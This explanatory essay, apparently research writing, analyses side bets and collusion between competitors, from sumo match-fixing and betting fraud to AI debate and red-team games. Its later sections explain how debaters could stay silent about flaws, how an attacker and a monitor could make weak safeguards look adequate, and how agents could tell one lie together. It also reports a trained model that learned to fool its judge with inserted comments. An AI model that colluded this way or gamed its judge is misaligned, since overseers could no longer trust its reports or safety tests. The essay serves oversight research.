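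The deal becomes possible when acceptance can depend on what the other player has promised, and payments can depend on whether everyone has accepted. Bob can then make his acceptance conditional on Alice making the exact promise they intended. If she makes a different one, the whole contract lapses and they play the original game, where both get 0. Yamada proves that this works for any number of players, provided that for each player the original game has an equilibrium that leaves that player no better off than the deal would. The others can then threaten to fall back on that equilibrium. The result still holds if no player may promise more than it earns in the game, as long as the deal leaves every player with at least zero.

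Later work also shows that the outcome depends on the form of the contract. *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2016) finds that two players who negotiate contracts reach an efficient outcome in every equilibrium that meets the paper's consistency condition. With more than two players, the outcome can be inefficient if each player is free to stay out of the negotiations. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers payments that a player receives only if it sticks to a prescribed strategy. It proves that in some two-player games no such payments can sustain the best outcome, because a player may gain by withdrawing its payment and changing its action at the same time. If a mediator combines the payments and actions in a single binding offer that players can only accept or reject as a whole, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium in every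 finite game.

In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead limit how much a player can promise at once. In each round, every player may commit, for each possible outcome, to pay another player a small amount or to destroy that money. All the players see these commitments and vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the commitments made so far.

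In the first prisoner's dilemma with a limit of 0.25 per round, Alice promises in each round to destroy another 0.25 of her own payoff if Bob contributes and she does not, and Bob makes the reverse promise. After eight rounds, letting the other contribute alone yields only 2 instead of 4, which is no better than contributing, so both can contribute and get 2. Alice might again try to make Bob the sole contributor, but she would have to promise him more than 1 in a single round. Promising 0.25 does not change what he does, and it alerts him to the attempt. He then votes to stop, neither contributes, and both get 0.

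Their theorem covers any finite game and any division of the largest possible total, under these conditions:

- The game has a starting equilibrium that small changes in the payoffs would shift only slightly, not abolish. Geffner and his co-authors call such an equilibrium non-degenerate.
- Every player strictly prefers the deal to that equilibrium.
- The limit per round is small enough, and the talks continue only if everyone agrees.

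The theorem shows that an equilibrium with the deal exists, but it doesn't show that the players will find it. In the example, stopping at once and contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. The players also have to agree on one of many possible divisions, and Geffner and his co-authors suggest a default such as equal shares.

"Welfare" in these theorems means the sum of the players' payoffs, and the principal is not a player. When both debaters coast, their total payoff is 10 instead of 6, so coasting maximises welfare even if the judge learns little. Jackson and Wilkie acknowledge this in a footnote about two firms that choose how much to produce. If the joint monopoly profit is 25, each firm's solo payoff is at least 20, so no stable deal gives them the monopoly. The footnote points out that this is inefficient for the firms but good for society, because the calculation leaves out consumers.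 When the firms set prices instead of quantities, the same model lets them share the monopoly profit.

### Paying for an action or betting on the result

All these results concern payments that depend on actions, and Jackson and Wilkie assume that a third party such as a court can observe those actions. In a debate, Alice could pay Bob not to challenge a particular claim, and the transcript would show whether he had complied. But it would not show how hard he had searched for errors, so a bet on the verdict is easier to enforce than a payment for searching less hard.

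A bet gives the debaters less control, though. If Alice wants Bob to concede one point and argue the rest convincingly, a payment to the loser gives him a reason to lose, but not to lose in that particular way. This doesn't matter if both debaters just want to save effort. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated contracts of both kinds, some paying for particular moves in a board game and others for reaching the goal.

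But a bet runs into a version of Jackson and Wilkie's problem if each side makes its promise separately. In the earlier contest where effort can take any value, the prize is 10 and effort costs each agent 2 if both compete honestly. Suppose Alice and Bob each promise to pay the other 5 after winning. Each then gets 5 whether they win or lose, so both stop trying. If Alice withdraws her promise while Bob's still stands, she gets 10 for winning and 5 for losing, and he gets 5 for winning and 0 for losing. Winning is now worth 5 more than losing to each of them, so both put in an effort of 1 at a cost of 0.5. On average, Alice nets 7 and Bob nets 2. Each agent would therefore prefer to make no promise while the other makes one.

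A clause like Yamada's solves this problem because it voids Bob's promise if Alice withdraws hers. An ordinary bet already works this way, since neither side owes anything until both have accepted. Agents may therefore find it easier to agree on a side bet than the early theory of side payments suggests, provided they can make a joint contract and not just separate announcements.

### Making the winner pay

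After the verdict, the winner has 10 and owes the loser 5. If keeping the money has no bad consequences, the winner will not pay. The loser can foresee this before the debate, so it will not coast. Wyse and colleagues found that language models broke 32% of their non-binding promises to pay for a partner's moves, with rates from 1% to 94% depending on the model.

People usually solve this problem with legally enforceable contracts, but courts are of little use here. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a legal person liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. Those people or companies may well be the ones cheated by the side bet.

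With escrow, the debaters don't need a court to enforce the deal. Each deposits 5 before the debate, and the escrow later gives both deposits to the loser. The winner receives the prize of 10 but loses its deposit, and the loser receives 10 from the escrow after depositing 5, so each gains 5 and neither has to trust the other. But both need 5 to begin with, and something has to hold the money and read the verdict.

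Ciliberto and colleagues have designed such a mechanism for legitimate business between agents. The agent that does the work runs inside an isolated program called the Airlock, which also holds the escrow. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof by machine. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. When the agent proves that it has done both, the Airlock releases 300 euros without asking the family. If the visa is refused or the deadline passes, the family gets the money back. Both sides can verify which software is running, so they don't have to trust whoever hosts it.

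Two debaters could adapt this design to a bet if the Airlock had a reliable source for the verdict. They might also use it to pay for actions that are hard to define, because Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose judgement the contract treats as true. The expert rates hotels in the travel example, but an expert could also judge whether Bob had held back. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the design for one agent under one contract, not for two opponents.

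Besides holding deposits, a trusted third party can help two players reach efficient deals by making their promises harder to cancel. Jackson and Wilkie show that adding a third player, with no actions or interests of its own, restores such deals, provided that the deal leaves each of the two players at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. Suppose Bob promises Alice 10 if he departs from an agreed plan. Alice can release him at no cost by promising him 10 if he departs, because the two payments cancel out. If he has also promised 10 to the third party, she must give him 20 to release him and gets only 10 back, so undoing the plan costs her 10.

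Without any enforcer, the debaters can still rely on future dealings. Suppose they expect to meet again, and that if the winner ever refuses to pay, they go back to honest contests for good. Let *t* be the amount that the winner owes today, *v* what each agent gains from the bet in every future contest, and *δ* the chance after each contest that there will be another. The expected value of the future deals is *v*(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + ...), so the winner will pay if

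*t* ≤ *vδ*/(1 − *δ*).

With an even split, *t* is 5. Each agent gets 5 with the bet and nets 3 in an honest contest, so *v* is 2. The condition becomes 5 ≤ 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which holds when *δ* is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. If the chance of another meeting is 0.8, the future deals are worth 8, so the winner pays. If the chance is 0.6, they are worth only 3, so the winner keeps the money.

A smaller bet is easier to sustain. If the winner owes 2.5, each agent still gains 1.5 per contest, and a *δ* of 0.625 is enough. If the winner owes 1, the gain is 0.72 and a *δ* of about 0.58 is enough. This is another reason to expect partial hedges instead of even splits, at least between agents without escrow. The arrangement fails if the agents know how many contests there will be. The winner of the last contest has no reason to pay, so both agents compete honestly in that contest whatever happened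 before. The winner of the second-last contest therefore loses nothing by refusing to pay, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier contest, back to the first.

Corrupt officials and their clients face the same problem, because no court will enforce a kickback. *Relational incentive contracts with collusion* (Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis, 2017) models a supervisor who hands out bonuses on a firm's behalf and takes kickbacks from the workers who receive them. The arrangement lasts only as long as both sides value continuing it. The supervisor sees each worker's output but not the effort behind it, much as a debater sees only the verdict. The worker can pay part of the kickback after the output is known, so a supervisor who withholds a promised bonus loses that part. The paper describes a real case in which a supplier paid the kickback only after the client had made all its contract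 payments. Debaters who receive the whole prize at once have nothing comparable to withhold, so they can punish a cheat only in later contests.

To keep a side deal without an enforcer, opponents must be able to recognise each other and remember what happened. Wyse and colleagues note that AI agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity requires, because someone can start and stop them at will. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which tested collusion between language-model agents but not bets, reports that wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion in all three models tested. Debaters with no record of earlier contests would need escrow or some other way to enforce a side bet.

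## What do betting and hedging do to contests between people?

A contestant that cannot trust its opponent to share the prize can hedge by betting against itself with a third party. Suppose the winner of a contest gets 10 and the loser nothing, and a bookmaker sells tickets that pay 1 each if one contestant loses. If that contestant secretly buys 12 tickets, it gets 10 from the organiser for winning or 12 from the bookmaker for losing. The tickets cost the same either way, so it makes 2 more by losing on purpose than by winning.

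A contestant needs the same number of tickets to profit from losing deliberately, however good it is. If it would win an honest contest with probability *p*, that contest is worth 10*p* to it, and a fair ticket that pays 1 on its defeat costs 1 − *p*. Buying *n* tickets and then losing deliberately leaves *n* − *n*(1 − *p*) = *np*, which is more than 10*p* whenever *n* is above 10. But strong contestants need less money and gain more. With 12 tickets, a favourite with an 80% chance of winning pays 2.4 and ends with 9.6 instead of 8, while an underdog with a 20% chance pays 9.6 and ends with 2.4 instead of 2.

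Unlike a bet between opponents, this one brings in money from outside the contest. But any bookmaker who learned that the contestant was buying these tickets would refuse to sell them at that price, so the contestant needs an anonymous market or a go-between.

A smaller bet weakens the incentive to win without reversing it. With 6 tickets, the contestant above still prefers to win, but by 4 instead of 10. Hedging company shares has a similar effect on an executive. Suppose an executive owns 1,000 shares priced at $50, and good management would raise the price to $70 while bad management would lower it to $30. The difference is worth $40,000 to the executive. Under a contract called a collar, a bank guarantees the executive at least $45 a share and keeps anything above $55, which cuts the difference to $10,000. The executive still owns every share, so a board that checks only shareholdings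 will think the incentive is intact.

That calculation doesn't show how much worse executives manage once they have hedged. A collar would change an AI agent's incentives in the same way, but people usually buy one because they dislike risk, and most of the models in the lottery experiments described earlier did not show that dislike.

### Sumo wrestlers who trade wins

Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, looked for signs of deals between opponents in sumo results. Each top-level wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Those with at least eight wins rise in the ranking and the others fall, so the eighth win is worth about 11 places, while any other win is worth about 3. Duggan and Levitt put the value of one place at roughly $3,000 a year. If a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the last day, the first stands to gain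 about $33,000 a year by winning and the second only about $9,000. Their combined gain is larger if the first wins, so both could benefit from a deal in which the second loses.

The data cover almost every top-level bout from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 in all. If luck alone had decided the bouts, 19.6% of wrestlers would have finished with seven wins and the same share with eight. Instead, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, day 15, wrestlers who could still reach or miss their eighth win beat opponents with less at stake about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, and there was no clear excess on day 11. Fixing an even bout raises one wrestler's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so if fixing explains the whole excess, about half of these last-day bouts were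 fixed.

Duggan and Levitt's best evidence that wrestlers who need a win aren't simply trying harder comes from the next meeting between the same two wrestlers, which happened within a year in about three quarters of cases. The wrestler who had needed the win now won about 7 percentage points less often than expected, and at the meeting after that his results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had won the decisive bout did unusually badly in the next one, while those who had lost it did about as well as in their other bouts against that opponent. Losing on purpose to return a favor explains a poor result against the same man weeks or months later, but extra effort on one day does not.

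A wrestler can return a favour by losing a later bout because a win is worth more to him at some times than at others. Suppose two equally good wrestlers meet in a bout that is decisive for one of them, so that a win is worth 11 places to him and 3 to his opponent. If the opponent loses on purpose, the first wrestler gets 11 places for certain instead of an even chance of them, an average gain of 5.5. The opponent gives up an even chance of 3 places, or 1.5 on average. At their next meeting, when a win is worth 3 places to each, the first wrestler loses on purpose, so he gives up 1.5 places and the opponent gains 1.5. Over the two bouts, the first wrestler gains an average of 4 places and the opponent breaks even, without any money changing hands.

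Breaking even gives a wrestler little reason to throw a match, and those who did so seem to have got back less than they gave up. Duggan and Levitt estimate that the winners returned about two thirds of their extra wins at the next meeting, and conclude that the losers must have received something else too. There were rumours of cash payments in the sport, but match results can't show whether anyone made them.

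Several other patterns fit a deal better than extra effort. The excess wins disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was reporting allegations of match-fixing, and when the opponent was competing for one of the tournament's cash prizes and so had his own reason to win. Veterans did better in decisive bouts than newcomers, which would make sense if a wrestler needs time to become known for returning favours. But pairs who had met often in the past year showed no larger excess than other pairs, although the theory of repeated dealings predicts that they would.

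Wrestlers live and train in groups called stables, and these groups seem to have traded favours too. When wrestlers from two stables had won 10 percentage points more of the other bouts between the stables that were decisive for them, a wrestler's chance of winning the present one was about 3 points higher. Similarly, an AI agent that will never meet the same opponent again might still expect that opponent to return a favour to one of the agent's copies.

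Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, extended the study to 390,000 bouts, up to July 2012, and included wrestlers in training. They first worked out who should buy wins and who should trade them. A star has cash and would probably win the next meeting anyway, so he would rather pay for a win than promise to lose that meeting. A middle-ranking wrestler has less cash and is less sure of winning next time, so he would rather trade. Trainees have little money and rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they can do neither. The ranking rewards trainees disproportionately for their fourth win, just as it rewards senior wrestlers for their eighth, but the study found no sign of fixing among the trainees in any period.

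Among middle-ranking wrestlers, the excess after 2000 was generally less than half as large as before. In February 2011, text messages that police had seized while investigating baseball betting proved that wrestlers were fixing bouts. The sumo association punished 23 people, and from May 2011 the pattern was too weak to detect. Hori and Iwamoto caution that the wrestlers may have stopped cheating or only learned to hide it better.

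A wrestler who needed a win returned the favor only if he got the win, so these deals were side bets settled in later bouts. The evidence on trainees suggests that such deals are hard to make between strangers with nothing to pay with, which describes many AI agents today. A simple debate also offers no gain from such a deal, because winning is worth the same 10 to both sides. A developer could create that gain by accident, for example by keeping only the models that win at least half of their debates. The next win would then be worth far more to a model one win short of that mark than to an opponent that had already reached it.

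### Bribes and betting odds

Once spectators can bet, somebody outside the contest may pay for a defeat. Bag and Saha (2016), in *Match-Fixing in a Monopoly Betting Market*, model a fixer who bribes players on one team to underperform and bets on the other team. The fixer pays the bribe *b* only if the bribed team loses. Winning is worth *w* to the players, and after a loss the authorities investigate with probability *α* and impose a fine *f* if they find a bribe. The players therefore compare *w* for a win with *b* − *αf* for a loss, and they prefer to lose if

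*b* ≥ *w* + *αf*.

With a prize of 10, a fine of 20 and a 10% chance of investigation, a bribe of 12 is enough. The size of the bribe needed doesn't depend on the team's chance of winning, as with the contestant who bets on its own defeat. The players have to trust the fixer to pay afterwards, and Bag and Saha assume he will.

Suppose the bribed team is certain to lose and the fixer's own expected fine is 3, which brings his total costs to 15. If he spends 100 on tickets at 0.80 each, they pay out 125, and he keeps 10 after costs. At 0.90 each, they pay out about 111, and the gain of 11 doesn't cover his costs. He breaks even at a price of about 0.87. If he spends 1,000 instead, he breaks even at about 0.985, because his winnings at any given price are ten times larger while the bribe stays the same. A contest with a small prize can therefore be profitable to fix if outsiders bet heavily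 on it. The principal of an AI contest can set the prize and the penalty for cheating but may have no control over the size of outside bets.

A bookmaker could keep the fixer out by raising ticket prices, but whether it wants to depends on whether it has competitors. In Bag and Saha's earlier 2011 model, bookmakers undercut each other's prices, which exposed uneven contests to fixing, with the favourite losing on purpose, but generally left even contests safe. A bookmaker without competitors may instead expose even contests to fixing. Its ordinary customers disagree widely about who will win, so it earns most when there is a clear favourite and it can sell many tickets on the likely loser. Without any fixing, its expected profit is 17% of its customers' money when the teams are equal and 42% when one team has only a one-in-eight chance of winning.

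Such a bookmaker can profit from turning an even contest into an uneven one. It sets odds that make a bribe worthwhile, loses money to the fixer, and recovers more by selling the public tickets on the team bribed to lose. If the fixer might bribe either team, the bookmaker has to offer attractive odds on both, which costs more, so it invites fixing less often. This works only if customers suspect nothing. Bag and Saha argue that if customers become suspicious of odds that look too good, the bookmaker does better by driving the fixer out.

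*Corrupt Bookmaking in a Fixed Odds Illegal Betting Market* (Bag and Saha, 2016) models a bookmaker who pays the bribe himself. He prefers to bribe the favourite, because its chance of winning has further to fall, and he may then get almost everyone to bet on it. Customers who suspect a fix may still buy a ticket, because they cannot tell whether a low price means that the bookmaker has bribed the team or only that he has heard bad news about it. Bag and Saha show that fixing can survive among such customers, but not that it is the bookmaker's best strategy.

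These models are theoretical, and they would fit an AI agent only if it valued what the fixer had to offer. But the fixer may not need to offer the agent anything. A company that runs one of two competing agents could bet on the other and instruct its own to lose. The company would forgo the prize and risk the penalty, so the same comparison applies to it, whatever the agent wants.

### Traders who decide the outcome

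In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay out if some event happens, and others read the price as a forecast. Some traders may be able to cause the event. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies two people, Alice and Bob, who each have some private information and will each cast a public vote of 0 or 1. The outcome is the average of the two votes. Before voting, Alice can trade with an automated market maker whose price starts at 0.5, and Bob may or may not trade after her. Under one standard rule, a trader earns the amount by which the trade reduces the squared distance between the price and the outcome.

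Suppose Alice raises the price to 0.75 and then votes 1. If Bob turns up, he can also vote 1, which makes the outcome 1, and earn 0.25² = 0.0625 by moving the price from 0.75 to 1. He earns the same if he votes 0, which makes the outcome 0.5, and moves the price back to 0.5. In equilibrium he votes 1, and Alice earns 0.5² − 0.25² = 0.1875. If she had raised the price to 0.80, Bob would have earned 0.09 by voting 0 and only 0.04 by voting 1, so he would have voted 0 and she would have lost 0.09. She can therefore take at most three quarters of the profit, and she leaves Bob the rest as his reason to vote with her. The market maker pays both their gains, and neither has paid the other or sent a message.

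Bob's vote no longer depends on what he knows, and Alice's price shows only which way she expects his information to lean. Yet the final price matches the outcome exactly, so anyone judging the market by its accuracy would think it had worked perfectly. Alice follows this plan even when Bob is unlikely to trade. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that his information favours 0, she follows it whenever the chance that he trades is above about 5%. Below that, she sets the price at her honest estimate of the outcome.

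This is collusion without a side payment, and it requires no memory or trust. It could arise among AI agents that forecast whether their own project will meet a target, if they profit from accurate forecasts and can make the project fail. However, the model assumes that each trader works out exactly how the other will respond. The AI traders in Galanis's markets often failed at such reasoning, although they had no influence over the answer.

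Manipulating an outcome is also more dangerous than manipulating a price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in randomly chosen directions in 817 markets, large enough to move the price by 5 percentage points. They could still detect the effect after 60 days, but other traders had partly reversed it. Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, but not by betting against someone who can make the outcome match the price.

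Prediction markets in the United States now ban people from trading on events they can influence. Kalshi's *Prohibited and Unlawful Trading Activity* bars anyone who has "any influence, direct or indirect" on the event. Its competitor Polymarket adopted a similar ban in March 2026, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). These rules go further than the law. InGame explains that American commodities law forbids manipulating an event to profit from a contract on it but has no general ban on insider trading, because futures markets exist partly so that businesses can trade on their own plans. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has also told exchanges to address the risk of manipulation before they list bets on whether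 someone will say certain words or attend an event.

Kalshi's *Stopping insider trading* describes a candidate for governor of California who, in an online video, appeared to be trading on his own race. Kalshi froze his account, banned him for five years and fined him. Its rule treats a candidate's bet on winning the same as a bet on losing, although only a bet on losing gives the candidate a reason to lose. Kalshi can enforce the rule because it links every trade to an account holder whose identity it has checked. Two AI agents that bet directly with each other would leave no such record.

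## How could an AI debate or red-team game turn cooperative?

Debaters can stop attacking each other even without a bet if the principal chooses a reward rule under which both gain or lose together. When they proposed debate, Irving and colleagues considered one such rule, rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, because training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. But the judge has no independent test of honesty, which is why the debate is needed. The agents could collect the reward by telling lies that are consistent with each other, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

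In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) sum up the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They trace it to two rules, one that rewards both debaters when both answers seem good and one that penalises both when the debate is inconclusive.

The second rule can give a debater a reason to stay silent about a flaw in the opponent's case. Suppose two evenly matched debaters, Alice and Bob, get 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and Bob notices a flaw in Alice's case that is hard to explain. If he raises it, there is a 20% chance that the judge gets confused and declares no winner. In the other 80% of cases, Bob wins 60% of the time, so his overall chance of winning is 0.48. If a draw gives each debater 1/2, his expected score from raising the flaw is 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.58, more than the 0.5 he expects from staying silent. If a draw gives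 both nothing, his expected score from raising it is only 0.48, so he keeps quiet, even though Alice has paid him nothing and may not know about the flaw.

### What the judge loses

A debater's silence about an opponent's argument is good evidence for that argument only if the debater was really looking for flaws. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 with people as debaters. The researchers treated an argument as correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it, and they told the judge that both debaters were trying their best to win.

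A judge whose debaters protect each other is roughly in the position of a judge who hears only one side. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic that got more reward the less the judge believed the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without an opponent. This fits the worry about inconclusive debates, though it could have other causes.

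Cooperation between debaters can help the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told models to work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for each side. Non-expert models judging the results were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But the principal in that study asked for cooperation aimed at finding the answer, whereas debaters who make a private bargain cooperate to increase their own payoffs.

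### A flaw that isn't worth reporting

A side bet can produce the same silence even when the official rewards are strictly opposed. Suppose the winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser 0. Bob can expose a flaw in Alice's case at a cost of 0.1, for example in computing time, and doing so raises his chance of winning by 0.3. Without a bet he gains 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so he exposes it. If the winner has to pay the loser *t*, winning is worth only 1 − 2*t* more than losing, as explained earlier. Exposing the flaw now pays only while

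0.3(1 − 2*t*) > 0.1,

that is, while *t* is below 1/3. A debater may therefore keep quiet about a flaw although it would still rather win than lose.

The threshold depends on the flaw. If exposing it costs Bob 0.02, he does so whenever *t* is below about 0.47, but if it costs 0.2, he does so only when *t* is below about 0.17. With a bet of 0.4, the debaters would still point out each other's glaring mistakes but stay silent about the subtle ones. The judge would see real criticism in the transcript, but mostly of the mistakes it was most likely to notice unaided.

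Now suppose each debater has found a flaw like the first one in the other's case, and that the flaws' effects cancel out if both debaters expose them. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

| Who exposes a flaw | No bet | Winner pays loser 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only Alice | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.46, 0.44 |
| Only Bob | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.44, 0.46 |
| Both | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

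Without a bet, each agent does better by exposing the other's flaw, whatever the other does, so both end with 0.4. With the bet, each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both get 0.5 and the judge hears about neither flaw.

The same bet works differently in a red-team game. Suppose the attacker gets 1 if it breaks through and the defender gets 1 if the defence holds. Searching for new attacks lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 50% of the time, while reusing old attacks succeeds 20% of the time. Without a bet, the attacker expects 0.4 from searching and 0.2 from reusing old attacks, so it searches. If the winner must give the loser 0.35, winning is worth only 0.3 more than losing. Searching then adds 0.09 to the attacker's expected payoff before the 0.1 is subtracted, so the attacker stops searching. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.41, and the defender's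 rises from 0.5 to 0.59.

In the debate, silence left each side's chance of winning at 50%, but here the deal lowers the rate of successful attacks from 50% to 20%. A principal who counts those attacks concludes that the system is much safer than it is.

Both sides may also want that conclusion for other reasons. Developers can test their safeguards by having one model attempt sabotage while another monitors it. If the monitor is a copy of the attacker, both might gain if inadequate safeguards look adequate. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists preventing collusion between AI agents and a monitoring system as an open problem. It also asks what "independent" should mean when a safety method relies on independent models.

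### What a deal requires

A side deal between opponents needs a joint gain, a way to transfer something of value now or return the favor later, a result both can see, and a reason to keep the bargain. These requirements are much harder to meet in some settings than in others.

| Requirement | One-off debate | Repeated training | Deployed agents with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gain | If effort is costly or both want the same verdict | If rewards include shared penalties, such as for length or draws | If looking for flaws uses up money or computing time |
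| Something to hand over or repay | Usually nothing | Not the reward itself, but perhaps a later defeat | Money or credits |
| Result both can see | Only if the agents are still running when the judge decides | Only if the program shows them the verdict | Usually |
| Reason to keep the bargain | Only with escrow | Weak without memory of earlier debates | Escrow, reputation or future business |

In training, the main obstacle to cooperation is that a program assigns the reward. Alice can promise Bob half of hers, but if she wins, the program still records 1 for her and 0 for him and adjusts the model accordingly. She could return the favor only by losing a later debate on purpose. That requires a memory of past debates, which most training schemes don't provide, and the two gain jointly only if some wins matter more than others, as they did for the sumo wrestlers. Irving and colleagues argue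 that even debaters who remember earlier debates have no reason to play differently, because a series of zero-sum games is itself zero-sum.

Deployed agents are the most likely to meet all four requirements. For example, two agents might bid for the same contract on behalf of different companies, each with a research budget and a payment account. They can transfer money, the customer announces the winner, and an escrow service can hold the stakes. Whether they have a joint gain depends on their goals, because saving its budget benefits an agent told to keep spending low but not one told to win at any cost.

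### When winning agents share a reward

Agents can also agree on a lie because of how a principal divides the reward among them. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a debate with any number of agents, all of whom know the right answer to a question with two possible answers. They answer one after another, each seeing the earlier answers. If they all agree, there is no debate. If they disagree, they present evidence over several rounds, and the human principal picks the better-supported answer without accounting for how the agents selected their evidence. The human then gives a reward of 1 to one randomly chosen agent among those that backed this answer, so agents on the winning side do better when they have fewer allies.

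Suppose each agent slightly prefers the human to be wrong, but the truth is slightly easier to support with evidence. Sornwanee proves that all the agents tell the truth if their number is even, and all lie if it is odd.

The smallest cases show why. With two agents, if the first lies, the second can win the debate by telling the truth and take the whole reward instead of an even chance of it. The first agent foresees this and tells the truth. With three agents, any two can outweigh the third. If the first tells the truth and the second lies, the third decides which side wins. It has an even chance of the reward on either side, so it lies because it slightly prefers to mislead the human. The first agent would therefore have no chance of the reward if it told the truth, so all three lie from the start and the human sees three experts who fully agree.

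If the agents instead slightly prefer the human to be right, but the truth is slightly harder to support, the pattern reverses, and panels with an odd number of agents tell the truth while panels with an even number lie. Adding one agent can therefore make an honest panel lie. The alternation depends on agents that foresee every later move and a judge who counts evidence precisely, so a real panel would probably not follow it exactly. But the result shows that agents can all tell the same lie without payments or messages.

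Sornwanee does not consider side payments, but a bet could overturn the honest result for two agents. Suppose each agent loses 0.1 whenever the human is right. Each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if both tell the truth and 0.5 if both lie. Both do better if both lie, but if the first lies, the second can get 0.9 by telling the truth. Now suppose they agree that whichever agent gets the reward will give half of it to the other. The second agent then gets only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by contradicting the lie, so it lies too. Any payment above 0.4 is enough.

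### Would strictly opposed rewards prevent it?

If the rewards are strictly opposed and the agents value nothing else, no deal can benefit both. The second condition is the weak point of this argument. Irving and colleagues mention an extreme case in which Alice hacks the software that runs the debate so that both agents win forever. Bob could win an honest debate by reporting her, but if the hack succeeds, he wins without doing so. A less dramatic case comes from the UK AISI agenda, which includes the question of how debate would change if an AI knew it was in training and wanted to avoid modification. Two debaters that both wanted this would share an interest that the reward rule doesn't cover.

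No published experiment seems to have tested this reply by letting AI debaters bet against each other or pay each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measures how debate works with stronger and weaker models, assumes that both debaters "faithfully engage in an adversarial debate". Prasad and Nguyen came closest to such a test, in a version of their study where each debater could see the other's stated "bet" on its own victory. The average opening bet was 63.5, almost the same as the 64.1 when bets were private, and no payments followed from the bets.

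The best available evidence concerns instructions to mislead, with no payment involved. Kenton and colleagues ran debates in which one model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Both could also lose points for bad formatting, and Bob for writing too much, so their combined reward was not quite constant.

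In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, told Alice to give a wrong answer and told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Whenever Alice complied, Bob's instructions required him to cover for her. Early in training, he often missed blatant errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was correct. But Alice earned more reward by solving the problems, so she learned to ignore her instructions. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in debates without misleading prompts. The judge still made more mistakes than in those debates, because training did not stop Bob from inventing errors in her work.

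In the main experiment, one version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding lowered his reward. Training therefore pushed him towards opposition under both honest and dishonest instructions.

This is encouraging for debates in training, but a bet is a harder test than a prompt, because a debater that follows the prompt acts against its reward, while a bet that really transfers value changes what the debater earns. Kenton and colleagues call the misleading prompts a relatively mild test, and they did not test models that had learned to be misaligned. Their debaters also had little to gain from mutual silence, because Bob lost no reward by writing a critique within the word limit. They would have more to gain if every word were penalized.

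### Do copies of one model compete or cooperate?

In self-play, the same model plays both roles. Neither side is stronger, so a liar is less likely to overpower an honest opponent. But copies may also find it easier to cooperate. If Alice and Bob are in identical positions and know that they reason identically, each can expect the other to make the same choice. Without a bet, only two outcomes in the earlier table are then possible. Either both stay silent and get 0.5, or both expose a flaw and get 0.4. A debater that reasons this way would stay silent even with no bet or other agreement.

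Whether training encourages such reasoning depends on how it assigns credit, so a shared reward is more dangerous than a shared model. Kenton and colleagues sampled several critiques of the same solution. Suppose Bob earns 0.7 for a critique that exposes an error and 0.5 for staying silent. Training then favours exposing the error, and Alice cannot retaliate because her solution is already fixed. Training the shared model on the sum of both roles' rewards would have the opposite effect, since mutual silence brings a total of 1 and mutual criticism only 0.8.

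Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which would make lies easy to discover. The same access could also help two debaters check that neither plans to break a deal.

Copies can also stop challenging each other without cooperating. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a version that has gone back to lying. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training, and found no clear sign of them.

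### Would enough exploration expose the deal?

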